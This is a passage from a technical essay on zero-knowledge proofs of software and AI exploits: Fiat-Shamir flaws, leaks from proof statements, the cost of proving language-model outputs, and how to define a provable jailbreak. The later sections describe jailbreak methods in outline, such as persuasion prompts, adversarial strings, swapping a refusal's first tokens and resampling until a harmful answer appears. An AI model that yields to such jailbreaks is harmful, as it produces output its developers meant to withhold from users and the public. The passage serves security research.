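The Fiat-Shamir method is secure only if the prover has to fix every relevant value before learning the challenge. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports that six proof systems broke this rule: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Each produced its challenges from a hash that left out some values the verifier later used in its checks.

In a simplified version of the attack, the verifier's final check is that 3v + 4 = 19, where the prover supplies v and the other numbers come from the hash. If the hash does not cover v, the prover can see the equation first and choose v = 5, whether or not the statement is true. If it does cover v, changing v also changes the 3, the 4 and the 19, so the prover has no fixed equation to solve. In the real systems, the attacker had to solve several equations together, but a computer could still do this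 easily.

All six flaws were in the proof-system layer, and a prover could use them to support false claims. OtterSec invited readers to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem on Jolt and Nexus. Four of the teams fixed their systems within a week of the report, while Ceno's team took about four months. The repairs needed only a line or two of code.

OtterSec suggests several reasons so many teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe the interactive version of a protocol and leave programmers to decide what to hash. In a system with many components, the programmers of each may assume that another component does the hashing. Hashing also takes time, so developers are tempted to leave values out. Ordinary tests do not reveal the problem because they use an honest prover.

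*How to Prove False Statements*, a 2025 paper by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, describes an attack that works even when programmers hash everything they should. It targets the standard GKR protocol and uses a specially written program that contains the same hash function as the proof system. The program can therefore calculate the challenge itself and arrange its computation so that a false output passes the check. For any ordinary program, the attacker can write one that behaves identically but allows this forgery.

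This attack undermines the assumption that a good hash function can safely replace a random verifier. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) places it in a wider debate over idealised security proofs, which can inspire confidence in schemes that are insecure in practice. In Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but does not expect it to break real systems, because it requires such contrived situations.

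For proofs of exploit, the risk depends on who writes the program, because the attacker has to plant the special code in it. A researcher who attacks a vendor's existing software has little chance to do this, especially if a bounty sponsor supplies the checking program. A prover who writes the checking program, as Google did, has more of a chance, so reviewers would need to examine the program closely.

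### Defences and their costs

Publishing the checking program lets outsiders look for mistakes. Ryan says Google's well-documented simulator and instructions are the only reason the forgery could be found and demonstrated. Publication also helps dishonest provers, who have no reason to report the mistakes they find. Publishing is still worthwhile for a public claim, because verifiers must read the program to judge what a proof means.

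Google could have blocked both of Ryan's tricks by checking the code number and qubits of each operation once, while loading the file. This would have added little computation, because the simulator goes through the circuit 141 times if it works on 64 test inputs at a time.

Audits require scarce expertise, and RISC Zero's auditors missed a critical flaw. AI tools are making this work cheaper, though forgers can use them too. zkSecurity reported in July 2026 that its AI auditor had found a bug in OpenVM that let a prover forge the result of any pairing check, a calculation on elliptic curves that many cryptographic systems use. In August the company released a tool for circuits written in the language Circom. It found up to 66 of 70 known bugs when pointed at the faulty circuits, and up to 40 of 56 when run on full codebases.

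Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that code matches a precise specification. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* describes the company's work with the security firm Nethermind on the core instructions of a newer SP1 version. The two companies used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and the processor's official specification.

A review by the Ethereum Foundation found the result narrower than "correctness" suggests. The work proved soundness for certain instructions, assuming that memory was consistent, that some lookup tables were right and that the mechanism connecting different parts of the proof worked. It did not cover whether an honest prover could always produce a proof, and zkSecurity describes a bug of that kind that the work missed.

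OpenVM had a similar gap. *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension* (Sun, 2026) announced in February that the system's basic instruction set had passed formal verification, but the pairing bug that zkSecurity reported in July was in a different part of OpenVM.

Verifying a zkVM would not have prevented Ryan's forgery, because the flaws were in Google's own program. Someone would also have had to verify the simulator against a specification that required a gate's qubits to differ. AI systems can now write many such proofs for Rust code, and Lean can check them, but people still have to make sure the specification contains the right rules.

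A verifier can also ask for proofs from two independent zkVMs, both tied to the same hash of the secret, so that a forger would need a usable flaw in each. For a circuit the size of Google's, this could add about eight hours of computing on Ryan's machine. It would have been a good defence against the SP1 bug of 2025, but it would not have stopped the erasing gate if both zkVMs had run the same simulator. A second, independently written simulator would protect better, but it would take specialists longer to build, and they could still make the same mistake as Google.

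## What a valid proof still gives away

A valid proof can still help an attacker. Zero knowledge protects the witness, which here is the exploit, but everyone can read the statement being proved. The formal definition gives the simulator the statement as input, so a protocol can satisfy the definition even if its statement contains strong hints about the exploit. The software that makes the proof can also leak the witness. Publishing a proof reveals that an attack exists and usually who has it.

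### Hints in the statement

Every statement names a target and a predicate, so attackers learn which program to search and what kind of harm is possible. The verifier must also know the size and layout of the proof circuit, which can depend on the exploit. Cuéllar and colleagues note that TinyRAM and their own MicroRAM reveal a limit on the number of execution steps. Pantry and Buffet, two earlier systems, copy the body of each loop into the circuit a fixed number of times, so they reveal a limit on the iterations of every loop.

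| System | What the verifier learns besides the target and the predicate |
|---|---|
| TinyRAM | A limit on the number of steps |
| Pantry and Buffet | A limit on the number of passes through each loop |
| vRAM | Every instruction the program executed |
| MSP430 toolchain | The number of steps in the circuit |
| Cheesecloth | A limit on the number of steps, which inputs are secret, and which unsupported features the exploit avoids |
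| Stack | A list of code snippets, at least one of which has a bug |
| zkPoEX | The starting state, and that the attack fits in one transaction |
| Google's proof | Limits on qubits, Toffoli gates and total operations, and the class of circuit |

In the toy lock, the step limit alone can reveal a lot about the exploit. Suppose reading each letter takes 10 processor steps and the rest of a successful run takes 200, so the nine-letter exploit needs 290. A limit of 1,000 steps would allow lines of up to 80 letters, but a limit of 290 rules out anything longer than nine. A programmer who knows that `name` has room for eight letters would then immediately try nine.

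Limits on individual loops can reveal which code is faulty. Suppose a lock reads three fields into arrays of eight characters each, and the statement allows 4, 4 and 9 passes through the loops that fill them. A reader would suspect the third field, because nine passes could overflow its array. The prover could hide this by allowing 64 passes through each loop, but the circuit would then need 192 copies of the loop bodies instead of 17. Cheesecloth avoids the problem by estimating how often each piece of code will run without looking at the exploit.

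Padding the total number of steps also makes proving slower. Doubling the step limit for the Heartbleed proof would roughly double its proving time, from 7 hours 45 minutes to more than 15 hours.

Preparing the target can reveal more than these numbers do. Anyone who saw the small program that called FFmpeg's video decoder would know to search the decoder and could ignore much of the rest of the code. Cuéllar and colleagues call for a formal way to analyse such leaks. Without one, researchers have to judge for themselves whether a statement is safe to publish.

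### What outsiders could infer from Google's limits

Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that their statement revealed two facts about the design: the circuit performed ordinary reversible logic on a superposition, and the full attack added points in windows. They considered both harmless because recent published designs had the same features. They also disclosed that the circuits cleared scratch qubits by measurement and that the attack needed about 4.5 qubits for each bit of the key.

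The resource limits allowed more specific guesses. Many earlier circuits did the division by Kaliski's method, a variant of Euclid's algorithm. Trail of Bits notes that a reversible version needs an extra qubit for each of about 512 rounds to record what the round did. The forged circuit used 1,164 qubits without keeping this record. Adding 512 would bring the total to 1,676, well above Google's limits of 1,175 and 1,425. An expert could therefore guess that Google had found a more compact way to record the division or had avoided Kaliski's method.

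Another clue was that Google's two qubit limits differ by 250, close to the 256 qubits needed to store one coordinate of a point. A common kind of quantum addition takes about 768 Toffoli gates on 256-bit numbers, or about 512 if the circuit has roughly 256 spare qubits. Schrottenloher, whose own two circuits differ by 254 qubits, attributes the gap between Google's circuits to the choice between these two additions.

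### Leaks from the software that makes the proof

Zero knowledge is a property of the messages a prover sends. It does not cover how long the prover's computer takes to produce them or which parts of memory it uses. Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger, in *Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, found potential timing leaks in several standard arithmetic libraries that proof systems use.

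Most of these proof systems calculate modulo a large prime. To add 9 and 7 modulo 13, a program has to subtract 13 from 16, whereas 3 plus 7 needs no subtraction. A program that skips unnecessary subtractions runs faster, but anyone who can detect the difference in running time learns something about the numbers. Libraries that leak this way are also used in implementations of popular hash functions such as Poseidon, which may process part of the witness.

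An attacker can detect such differences through the cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor share. In a Flush+Reload attack, a spy program removes some shared code or data from the cache, waits, and then measures how long it takes to read it again. A read from the shared cache takes about 30 to 40 clock cycles, while a read from main memory can take 300. A fast read means that the prover used that code or data during the wait.

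The spy program must run on the same processor as the prover, which is more likely on a shared server than on a researcher's own computer. A researcher who uses an online proving service faces a simpler risk, because the service receives the exploit itself.

Mukherjee and colleagues studied proofs that a secret item belongs to a public list, and none of their examples involved proving an exploit. They also describe a 2020 attack in which Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson used timing to identify the recipients of private payments in Zcash and Monero. Programmers can prevent many of these timing leaks by writing code that always takes the same time, which Mukherjee and colleagues found adds relatively little computation.

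### Short proofs that are not zero knowledge

A researcher can also mistakenly publish a proof that isn't zero-knowledge. Many systems produce short proofs that a computation is correct but don't hide its inputs. SP1's STARKs, which Google kept private, are an example. Checking such a proof doesn't reveal the mistake, because the proof can be just as convincing as a zero-knowledge one.

A short proof can reveal a lot about a long secret, as Nicolas Mohnblatt explains in Bain Capital Crypto's *Chosen-Instance Attack* (2024). These proof systems encode the witness as a polynomial, and each proof reveals the polynomial's value at one or more random points.

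Suppose the witness is the pair of numbers 65 and 67, and the prover encodes them as the heights of the line 65 + 2t at t = 0 and t = 1. One proof reveals that the line's height is 75 at t = 5, and another reveals that it is 83 at t = 9. Two points determine a line, so anyone with both proofs can work out the witness. In general, recovering a polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 points.

The attacker collects enough points by asking for several proofs that have the same witness but differ in a public detail, such as a serial number that prevents reuse. In a bounty claim, the payment address could be the detail that differs. Some widely used systems reveal 20 to 50 points in each proof. At 50 points per proof, recovering a polynomial that encodes a million values would take about 20,000 proofs, so a researcher who publishes only a few is unlikely to reveal a long witness this way.

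If the prover adds no randomness, the same statement and witness always produce the same proof, so even one proof can be used to test guesses at the witness. An attacker with ten candidate inputs could make a proof from each and see whether any matched the published one.

### How Google's secret came out

Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, matched Google's withheld circuits in 63 days.

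| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher reports using about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates, although the published figures for a single addition suggest a reduction of about 11%. In simulation, his circuits succeeded on 10,000 random inputs. The simulation replaced components such as adders with ordinary arithmetic, so it was less detailed than Google's gate-by-gate test, but anyone can inspect the design and run the code.

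The main idea came from Google's own October 2025 paper on decoded quantum interferometry, a different quantum algorithm that also needs efficient multiplication. Gidney writes that the Google group knew its earlier papers were enough to reveal the secret. Quantum circuits for different purposes share adders, multipliers and table lookups, so hiding an improvement to one circuit means keeping it out of papers about the others too.

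The method records the steps of Euclid's algorithm and then replays them. To multiply a number y by 5 modulo 13, the circuit starts with the pair (13, 5). If the number on the right is even, the circuit halves it. If it is odd, the circuit puts the smaller number on the left, subtracts it from the other and halves the result:

> (13, 5) → (5, 4) → (5, 2) → (5, 1) → (1, 2) → (1, 1) → (1, 0)

The circuit keeps a record of its choices in place of the number 5. It then starts from (y, 0) and undoes the steps in reverse order:

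> (y, 0) → (y, y) → (y, 2y) → (5y, y) → (5y, 2y) → (5y, 4y) → (13y, 5y)

Since 13y is 0 modulo 13, only 5y remains, so the circuit has multiplied y by 5. It can now turn the record back into 5. Running the procedure backwards divides by 5. Earlier circuits calculated an inverse first and then multiplied separately, which took more space and gates.

The record is compact because each step has only three possible outcomes. Three steps therefore have 27 possible combinations, which fit into five bits. For 256-bit numbers, Schrottenloher's formula allows about 400 steps, so the record takes about 667 qubits. Two more 256-bit numbers bring the total to 1,179, close to the 1,192 qubits in his smaller circuit.

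### Gidney's case against secrecy

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on the day his paper appeared and gave three reasons not to share research this way again.

Secrecy attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thinks wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred.

Knowing that a solution exists can also make it much easier to find. Gidney mentions George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. A researcher who knows that a circuit with 1,175 qubits exists will not assume that 1,500 is the best possible and give up there.

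A proof hides the method but identifies someone who knows it, so criminals or governments could threaten that person. Gidney argues that if powerful quantum computers already existed, it would be foolish to announce that you alone knew how to make attacks much more efficient. Gidney concludes that researchers should publish openly, because these proofs have negligible benefits and many drawbacks.

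### The public contest

Google's paper also led to the ECDSA.Fail contest. By July 26, 2026, more than 100 people had taken part, many of them using AI agents, and the organisers had accepted over 400 improvements. Long and colleagues scored each circuit by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of Toffoli gates, so lower scores were better.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
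| Starting point of the contest | 2,715 | 3,960,753 | 10.75 billion |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2,100,000 | 2.99 billion |
| Best contest circuit on July 26 | 1,151 | 1,299,453 | 1.50 billion |
| July circuit adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1,684,161 | 1.96 billion |
| Later contest circuit | 1,321 | 952,707 | 1.26 billion |

The contest's task is slightly easier than Google's because the circuit's designer knows one of the two points in advance. In the full attack, the circuit has to choose that point from a table while in superposition. The adapted version can do this and gave correct results on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs. Long and colleagues warn that the comparison with Google is still inexact because the two groups count resources differently. *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that another circuit, from October, needed only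 893 qubits while staying within Google's published limit on Toffoli gates.

The contest supports Gidney's point about attention, but it is weaker evidence that the bare announcement made the problem easier. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* that the contestants adopted the record-and-replay method only after Schrottenloher had published his version. Much of the later progress therefore built on open research. The researchers also say that the contest's records do not show how much of the improvement was due to AI agents.

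According to Coinlive, Sreeram Kannan, who launched the contest, said that two young researchers had used AI agents to reproduce about 80% of Google's undisclosed result in a weekend. It is unclear what 80% means, and Kannan had a contest to promote, so this is weak evidence of how easily others could have found the circuits.

Google's public test may also have helped the contestants. The contest checked circuits the same way, and AI agents can make many small changes and keep those that pass such a test with a better score. A precise predicate for a software exploit could help attackers similarly, especially if the prover also publishes a program that sets up the target and checks each attempt.

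### When secrecy could still be worthwhile

Google's proof gave defenders planning figures two months before Schrottenloher's paper, but publishing the circuits in March would have given them the same figures just as early. The proof's only advantage over open publication was that it delayed attackers, and in 2026 no quantum computer was large enough to run the circuits.

Open publication also gave defenders better evidence. Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, argues in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) that Schrottenloher's circuits supplied the evidence that the claim had lacked.

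A proof that delays rediscovery of an ordinary software flaw, such as one in a browser, by 63 days could be very valuable, because the vendor may be able to release a patch in that time. Replacing Bitcoin's cryptography will take far longer, so the same delay might do little to protect people who own bitcoin.

Software flaws may also be harder to rediscover. Google's circuit improved a well-studied calculation, and its main idea had already been published, but there may be no published clues to a mistake in one program. Schrottenloher was also unusually well placed to find the answer because he had co-written the earlier design by Chevignard and colleagues, which used very few qubits. He might have reached the same result without Google's announcement. One reproduction is not enough to separate the effects of the announcement, the published clues and his expertise.

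Experts did not know how far they could shrink a point-addition circuit, so they learned something new from Google's limits. Proving that a large program contains a bug reveals less, because most people already assume it does. But a proof that a particular version has a serious flaw still helps attackers, because they can then concentrate their search on that version.

A researcher can reduce these risks by giving the proof only to the vendor, preferably as an interactive proof. If a public warning is necessary, the researcher can post a proof file anonymously and include a hash commitment in the statement. The researcher could then stay hidden while the flaw was dangerous and claim credit afterwards by opening the commitment to show who had the exploit.

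Even if nobody rediscovers the attack, defenders will eventually need the details. Trail of Bits says current best practice is to publish them about 30 days after a patch becomes available. The delay gives users time to install the patch before unskilled attackers can copy the exploit. Publication helps defenders who rely on technical information and lets other researchers build on the work. The maker of the toy lock could learn from a proof that the lock is unsafe, but would need the exploit to test a repair. Other manufacturers would need an explanation of the flaw to check their own locks for it.

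## What it costs to prove what a language model said

A proof about an attack on an AI model must first show that a particular model gave a particular answer. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, most models use nearly all of their weights, the numbers they learned in training. Such a model with 70 billion weights does about 70 billion multiplications per token, or about 70 trillion to read a 500-token prompt and write a 500-token answer. If each multiplication needed one gate, and each gate took 0.14 microseconds as in Mac'n'Cheese, the proof would take nearly four months. The best systems of late 2026 could probably do it in a few minutes.

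### Multiplication, softmax and rounding

Most of the multiplications come from multiplying large matrices, and a prover does not have to prove them one by one. To check that A times B equals C, a verifier can choose a random list of numbers r and test whether A(Br) equals Cr. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover claims that C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (1, 10), Br is (65, 87), and both A(Br) and Cr are (239, 543). If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, Cr would have been (239, 553), and the check would have failed.

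Proof systems for language models use a related method called sumcheck. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that sumcheck makes the prover's extra work grow with the number of entries in the input matrices A and B instead of the number of multiplications. One matrix product in the model Qwen2.5-32B takes about 580 billion multiplications for 4,096 tokens, but its input matrices have only 163 million entries.

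Softmax is harder. For each token, the model scores every earlier token for relevance, then uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight for score sᵢ is

> exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …).

Softmax is slow to prove because it takes the exponential of every attention score, and proof circuits can add and multiply but can't calculate an exponential directly. Qwen2.5-32B computes a separate set of scores in 40 attention heads in each of its 64 layers, so 4,096 tokens produce about 21 billion scores. In tests of *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time for 512 tokens on models with one to two billion parameters.

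The usual solution is a lookup table of precomputed exponentials. Suppose the scores are 3, 2 and 0. The circuit subtracts each from the highest score, which gives 0, 1 and 3, and looks up 1,024 × exp(−x), rounded to a whole number. The results are 1,024, 377 and 51, which add up to 1,452. The first weight is therefore 1,024/1,452, or about 0.7052, and the exact value is 0.7054.

Rounding needs lookups too. A proof circuit works with whole numbers, so it might store 0.37 and 0.52 as 37 and 52. Their product is 1,924, which the circuit has to divide by 100 and round down to 19. The prover supplies the 19 and a remainder of 24, and the circuit checks that 19 × 100 + 24 = 1,924 and that the remainder is between 0 and 99. The circuit can do that last check by looking up the remainder in a table of permitted values.

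Solberg's system, Sable, needs 108 billion lookups for 4,096 tokens. It checks them together by comparing two sums of fractions:

> 1/(Z − a₁) + 1/(Z − a₂) + … = the sum of m(v)/(Z − v) over every table entry v.

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the values the prover looked up, m(v) is the number of times the prover looked up entry v, and Z is random. If the prover looked up 1, 1 and 3, both sides equal 2/(Z − 1) + 1/(Z − 3). A value that is not in the table normally leaves a fraction on the left with no match on the right.

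But Sable calculates modulo a prime p of about 2.1 billion. If a cheating prover used the same false value a exactly p times, the fractions would add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, and the check would miss the false value. With 108 billion lookups, a prover could do this, so Sable checks them in groups of at most 1.07 billion.

### Systems from 2024 to 2026

zkLLM (2024) was the first well-known system to prove the outputs of models with billions of parameters. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to Llama-2-13B and then 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. For Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a proving time of 388 seconds, a proof size of 183 kB and a checking time of 2.4 seconds.

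*DiFR* also repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would need 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proving. The estimate is far too high because it assumes a new commitment and a new proof for every token. The weights do not change, so the prover can commit to them once. Once the answer exists, a single pass over the prompt and the answer shows which token the model would have produced at every position. Solberg uses this to cover a whole answer with one proof.

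Several later systems focused on GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, is meant to detect companies that secretly serve a smaller model than they advertise. It proves a run of GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a CPU. ZKTorch, a general compiler for AI models, took about 2,646 seconds per token on Llama-2-7B. Jolt Atlas adapts the lookup methods of the zkVM Jolt to neural networks. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured DeepProve on 32 CPU threads with 16 tokens. Proving took from 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 to 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large.

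*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits the model into layers and proves each one separately, which lets many machines share the work. The proofs for a 12-layer GPT-2 would total about 83 KB, and the projected proving time for the whole model is about 14 minutes. But the largest complete layer that Wang proved had a width of 128, while GPT-2's layers have a width of 768.

Two systems released in November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, produced proofs for much larger models on a single GPU (graphics processor). Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for users to check that a router or an attacker has not substituted another model. The test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s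 FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

| System and model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | H100 | 59 s alone, or 9 s each in a batch of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
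| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 345.7 MiB | 40 s |

The FlashProve times come from the speeds in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), which are 17.41 tokens per second for one request and 111.23 for a batch of 24. Proving with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Solberg measured a ratio of 41 to 50 for Sable, but against a slower way of running the model. Against a fast commercial-style server, Sable's ratio is about 90.

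FlashProve's zero-knowledge proofs hide the model's weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after the text so far. An optional mode checks every token of an answer by a looser rule. Sable checks every token and whether the answer stopped where it should have, but its proofs are not zero knowledge. Both systems are designed for a verifier who already knows the prompt, so a proof of attack would have to move the prompt from the public statement to the secret witness.

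FlashProve also shows how hard it is to rule out the kind of mistake that let Trail of Bits forge Google's proof. Its developers proved the protocol sound in Lean and wrote one of its two verifiers in Lean. But they do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

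### Proving only a sample

One way to reduce the work is to commit to the whole calculation but prove only randomly chosen parts. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) did this for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, in a single run. The *Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs* system opens a few paths through the network, which the verifier can check in about 12 milliseconds.

Sampling is a poor way to prove an attack, although it works well against a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, because that changes most of the calculation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) states that a prover with the default settings could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. A dishonest researcher might need to change only the first few tokens, from "I can't help" to "Here is how", for the model to continue with a harmful answer. Lowering the permitted fraction from a half to a tenth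 takes about 6.6 times as much proving work and still lets the prover replace about 50 tokens in a 500-token answer.

### The cost of one 500-token answer

Sable's published times allow a rough estimate for an open model with 70 billion parameters, under these assumptions:

- The prompt has 500 tokens and so does the answer. The model never has to read the last token it writes, so the proof covers 999 positions.
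- The model uses all its parameters for every token.
- Someone has already committed to the weights.
- Proving time consists of a fixed part and a part proportional to the number of tokens. Sable took 92.5 seconds for one sequence of 4,096 tokens and 253.1 seconds for four, which implies about 39 seconds plus 0.0131 seconds per token.
- Both parts grow in proportion to the number of parameters, from 32 billion to 70 billion.
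- The prover rents the same GPU at the $2.50 an hour that Solberg assumes, in a machine with enough memory.

The proving time is then

> (39 + 999 × 0.0131) × 70/32 ≈ 114 seconds,

which costs about 8 cents. The proof would probably be larger than 100 MiB, because even a short answer requires opening the commitment to all the weights.

That proof would not be zero knowledge. Scaling FlashProve's speed for a single request from the 16 billion parameters Maverick uses per token to 70 billion gives about 250 seconds, or 17 cents at the same hourly price. In a full batch, it would take about 39 seconds per answer. The proof would use the looser rule for checking tokens, and 999 positions only just fit within FlashProve's limit of 1,024.

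A single answer should therefore take two to four minutes and cost less than 20 cents. Scaling up the zkLLM figure for a 2,048-token pass gives about 35 minutes. ZKTorch's rate gives about five months if every token needs its own proof. These estimates exclude the judge, the model or rule that decides whether the answer is harmful. If the judge is another language model, the prover has to prove its run too. Multiple attempts would take more proving than one, but a researcher can search for an attack at normal speed and prove only the final run.

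### The model proved and the model deployed

Companies normally run language models with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each operation. In the common 16-bit format BF16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests it is handling together, so the same prompt can give slightly different results. If these differences change one token, all the text that follows can change too.

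A proof needs a calculation with one definite result, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses integer arithmetic. On a standard text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different next token from the BF16 model at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

If mismatches were independent, Sable's answer would diverge from the original after about seven tokens on average, and a 500-token answer would almost never be identical. Models' predictions are often more confident on their own text than on someone else's, so real answers may agree for longer. The two versions also have similar abilities. Solberg found that the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

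An attack that works by persuasion, such as a long role-playing story, therefore has a good chance of working on both the real model and the integer version. A string of odd characters, tuned by computer until it barely gets the model to comply, could easily work on only one. An honest researcher may then be unable to prove an attack that works on the real model, because it fails on the integer version. There is also room for cheating, since a dishonest researcher could search the integer version for a weakness the real model lacks. Requiring a proof that the same secret prompt works on two different integer versions would make such cheating harder.

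It might be impossible to prove how a model responded to some unusual prompts. Sable's integer model has no defined result if an intermediate value goes outside its permitted range, and the prover then has to stop. Solberg treats this mainly as a way for a server to refuse a request. This limitation could matter more for attacks, since a prompt that makes a model behave strangely may also make its internal values extreme.

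Song avoids an integer version by checking each sampled part of the real floating-point calculation against a reference, with a margin for rounding. In tests on five models, the method rejected none of 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix calculations. But it has the weakness of all sampled proofs. The largest complete proofs so far are for models of up to 4 billion parameters, and Song has not yet proved that the fastest version of the system is zero knowledge.

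Deployed models usually choose each token at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. Sable can prove these choices by deriving the random numbers from a seed that depends partly on a number from the user. A public proof of attack may have no user, so the prover could supply that number too. A prover whose prompt produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries could then get a passing proof by trying about 1,000 numbers. A verifier can prevent this by supplying the number later, as in the interactive MSP430 proofs.

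A commercial service also adds hidden instructions to the user's prompt, and may use separate filters to block dangerous prompts and answers. These aren't part of the weights, so a proof about an open model's weights alone can show that the model produced an answer, but not that anyone could get the same answer from a chatbot built on it.

### Closed models

A researcher who attacks a closed model doesn't have its weights and so cannot generate any of these proofs alone. The developer could instead publish a commitment to the weights and prove each answer. With FlashProve, the commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. The commitment must hide the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal enough to recover every weight, which is harmless only if the weights are already public.

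For an open model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights. For a closed model, verifiers have to trust the developer, or an auditor with access, that the commitment matches the named model. They do not have to trust the developer about individual answers, but the developer has to cooperate and may not want to certify its own model's worst output. The researcher would also need a second proof to keep the prompt secret, because the developer's proof is for a visible prompt. This second proof would show in zero knowledge that the researcher has a valid developer's proof for the secret prompt and that the judge classifies the answer as harmful.

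A developer could instead sign a record of each prompt, answer and model version, which would take much less computation. Song rejects signed receipts because they come from the party whose cheating the user wants to detect. That objection holds for a customer who suspects a secret switch to a cheaper model. It is much weaker for a proof of attack, where the researcher is the one suspected of cheating and the developer has little reason to sign a false record that makes its own model look bad. The researcher would then only have to prove that the signature is valid and that the judge finds the signed answer harmful.

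A researcher does not need the developer's help to attack the live service and prove what it sent back, but an ordinary recording of the session is not sufficient proof. Web services encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, and both ends of a session hold the same keys, so a user could write a fake answer and encrypt it exactly as the service would have.

TLSNotary prevents this by splitting the user's copy of the session keys between the user and a notary, who run the user's side of the session together by multi-party computation. The user therefore cannot forge an answer, and the notary cannot read the messages. The notary then signs a commitment to the session. DECO, which Fan Zhang, Ari Juels and colleagues described in 2020, works similarly. The user must commit to the service's encrypted reply before receiving the verifier's share of the key. People often call such schemes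 "zkTLS".

With an attested session, only the judge and a few checks on the transcript have to run inside the proof. The service runs the model as usual, with its own arithmetic, random choices, hidden instructions and filters, so the result applies to the model as deployed. Verifiers have to trust the notary not to collude with the researcher. They must also trust the service about which model answered, because the session shows only what the service sent, not how it produced it. A researcher could still repeat a prompt thousands of times and present only the session that worked.

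Secure hardware can attest to the run itself, as in sealed-glass proofs, if the signed statement also identifies the weights. The processor runs the real floating-point model at close to normal speed and can keep the prompt private. Song objects that verifiers must then trust the chip maker's master keys and firmware, and that the method ties them to particular processors. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it promises for the H100. This is a serious gap if the researcher making the proof owns the machine, because they could tamper with the chip. For a closed model, the developer would have to provide the secure machine. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published an early sketch of such a system, in which a server releases keys only if every stage of the machine's start-up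 matches a known-good version.

In most of these arrangements the developer can see the prompt because, as Wang points out, a company that runs a model for its users receives their prompts in plain text and can log them. A zero-knowledge proof about a commercial chatbot therefore hides the attack only from third parties, such as rival companies, the public and other attackers. The researcher also has less to sell, because an attested session may reveal roughly when the attack took place, and the developer can search its logs for that time. To hide the prompt from the developer too, the researcher has to find and prove the attack on an open model, using their own computer.

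## Defining a successful jailbreak precisely enough to prove

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it does something its developer meant it to refuse. Proving one in zero knowledge requires a predicate that separates success from failure. For a memory error, the predicate comes from the program. The array `name` in the toy lock ends after eight characters, so a ninth character falls outside it, and anyone with the compiled program can check this. A language model has no such boundary between harmless and harmful text. Whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it, whether it is correct and what the reader could have found elsewhere.

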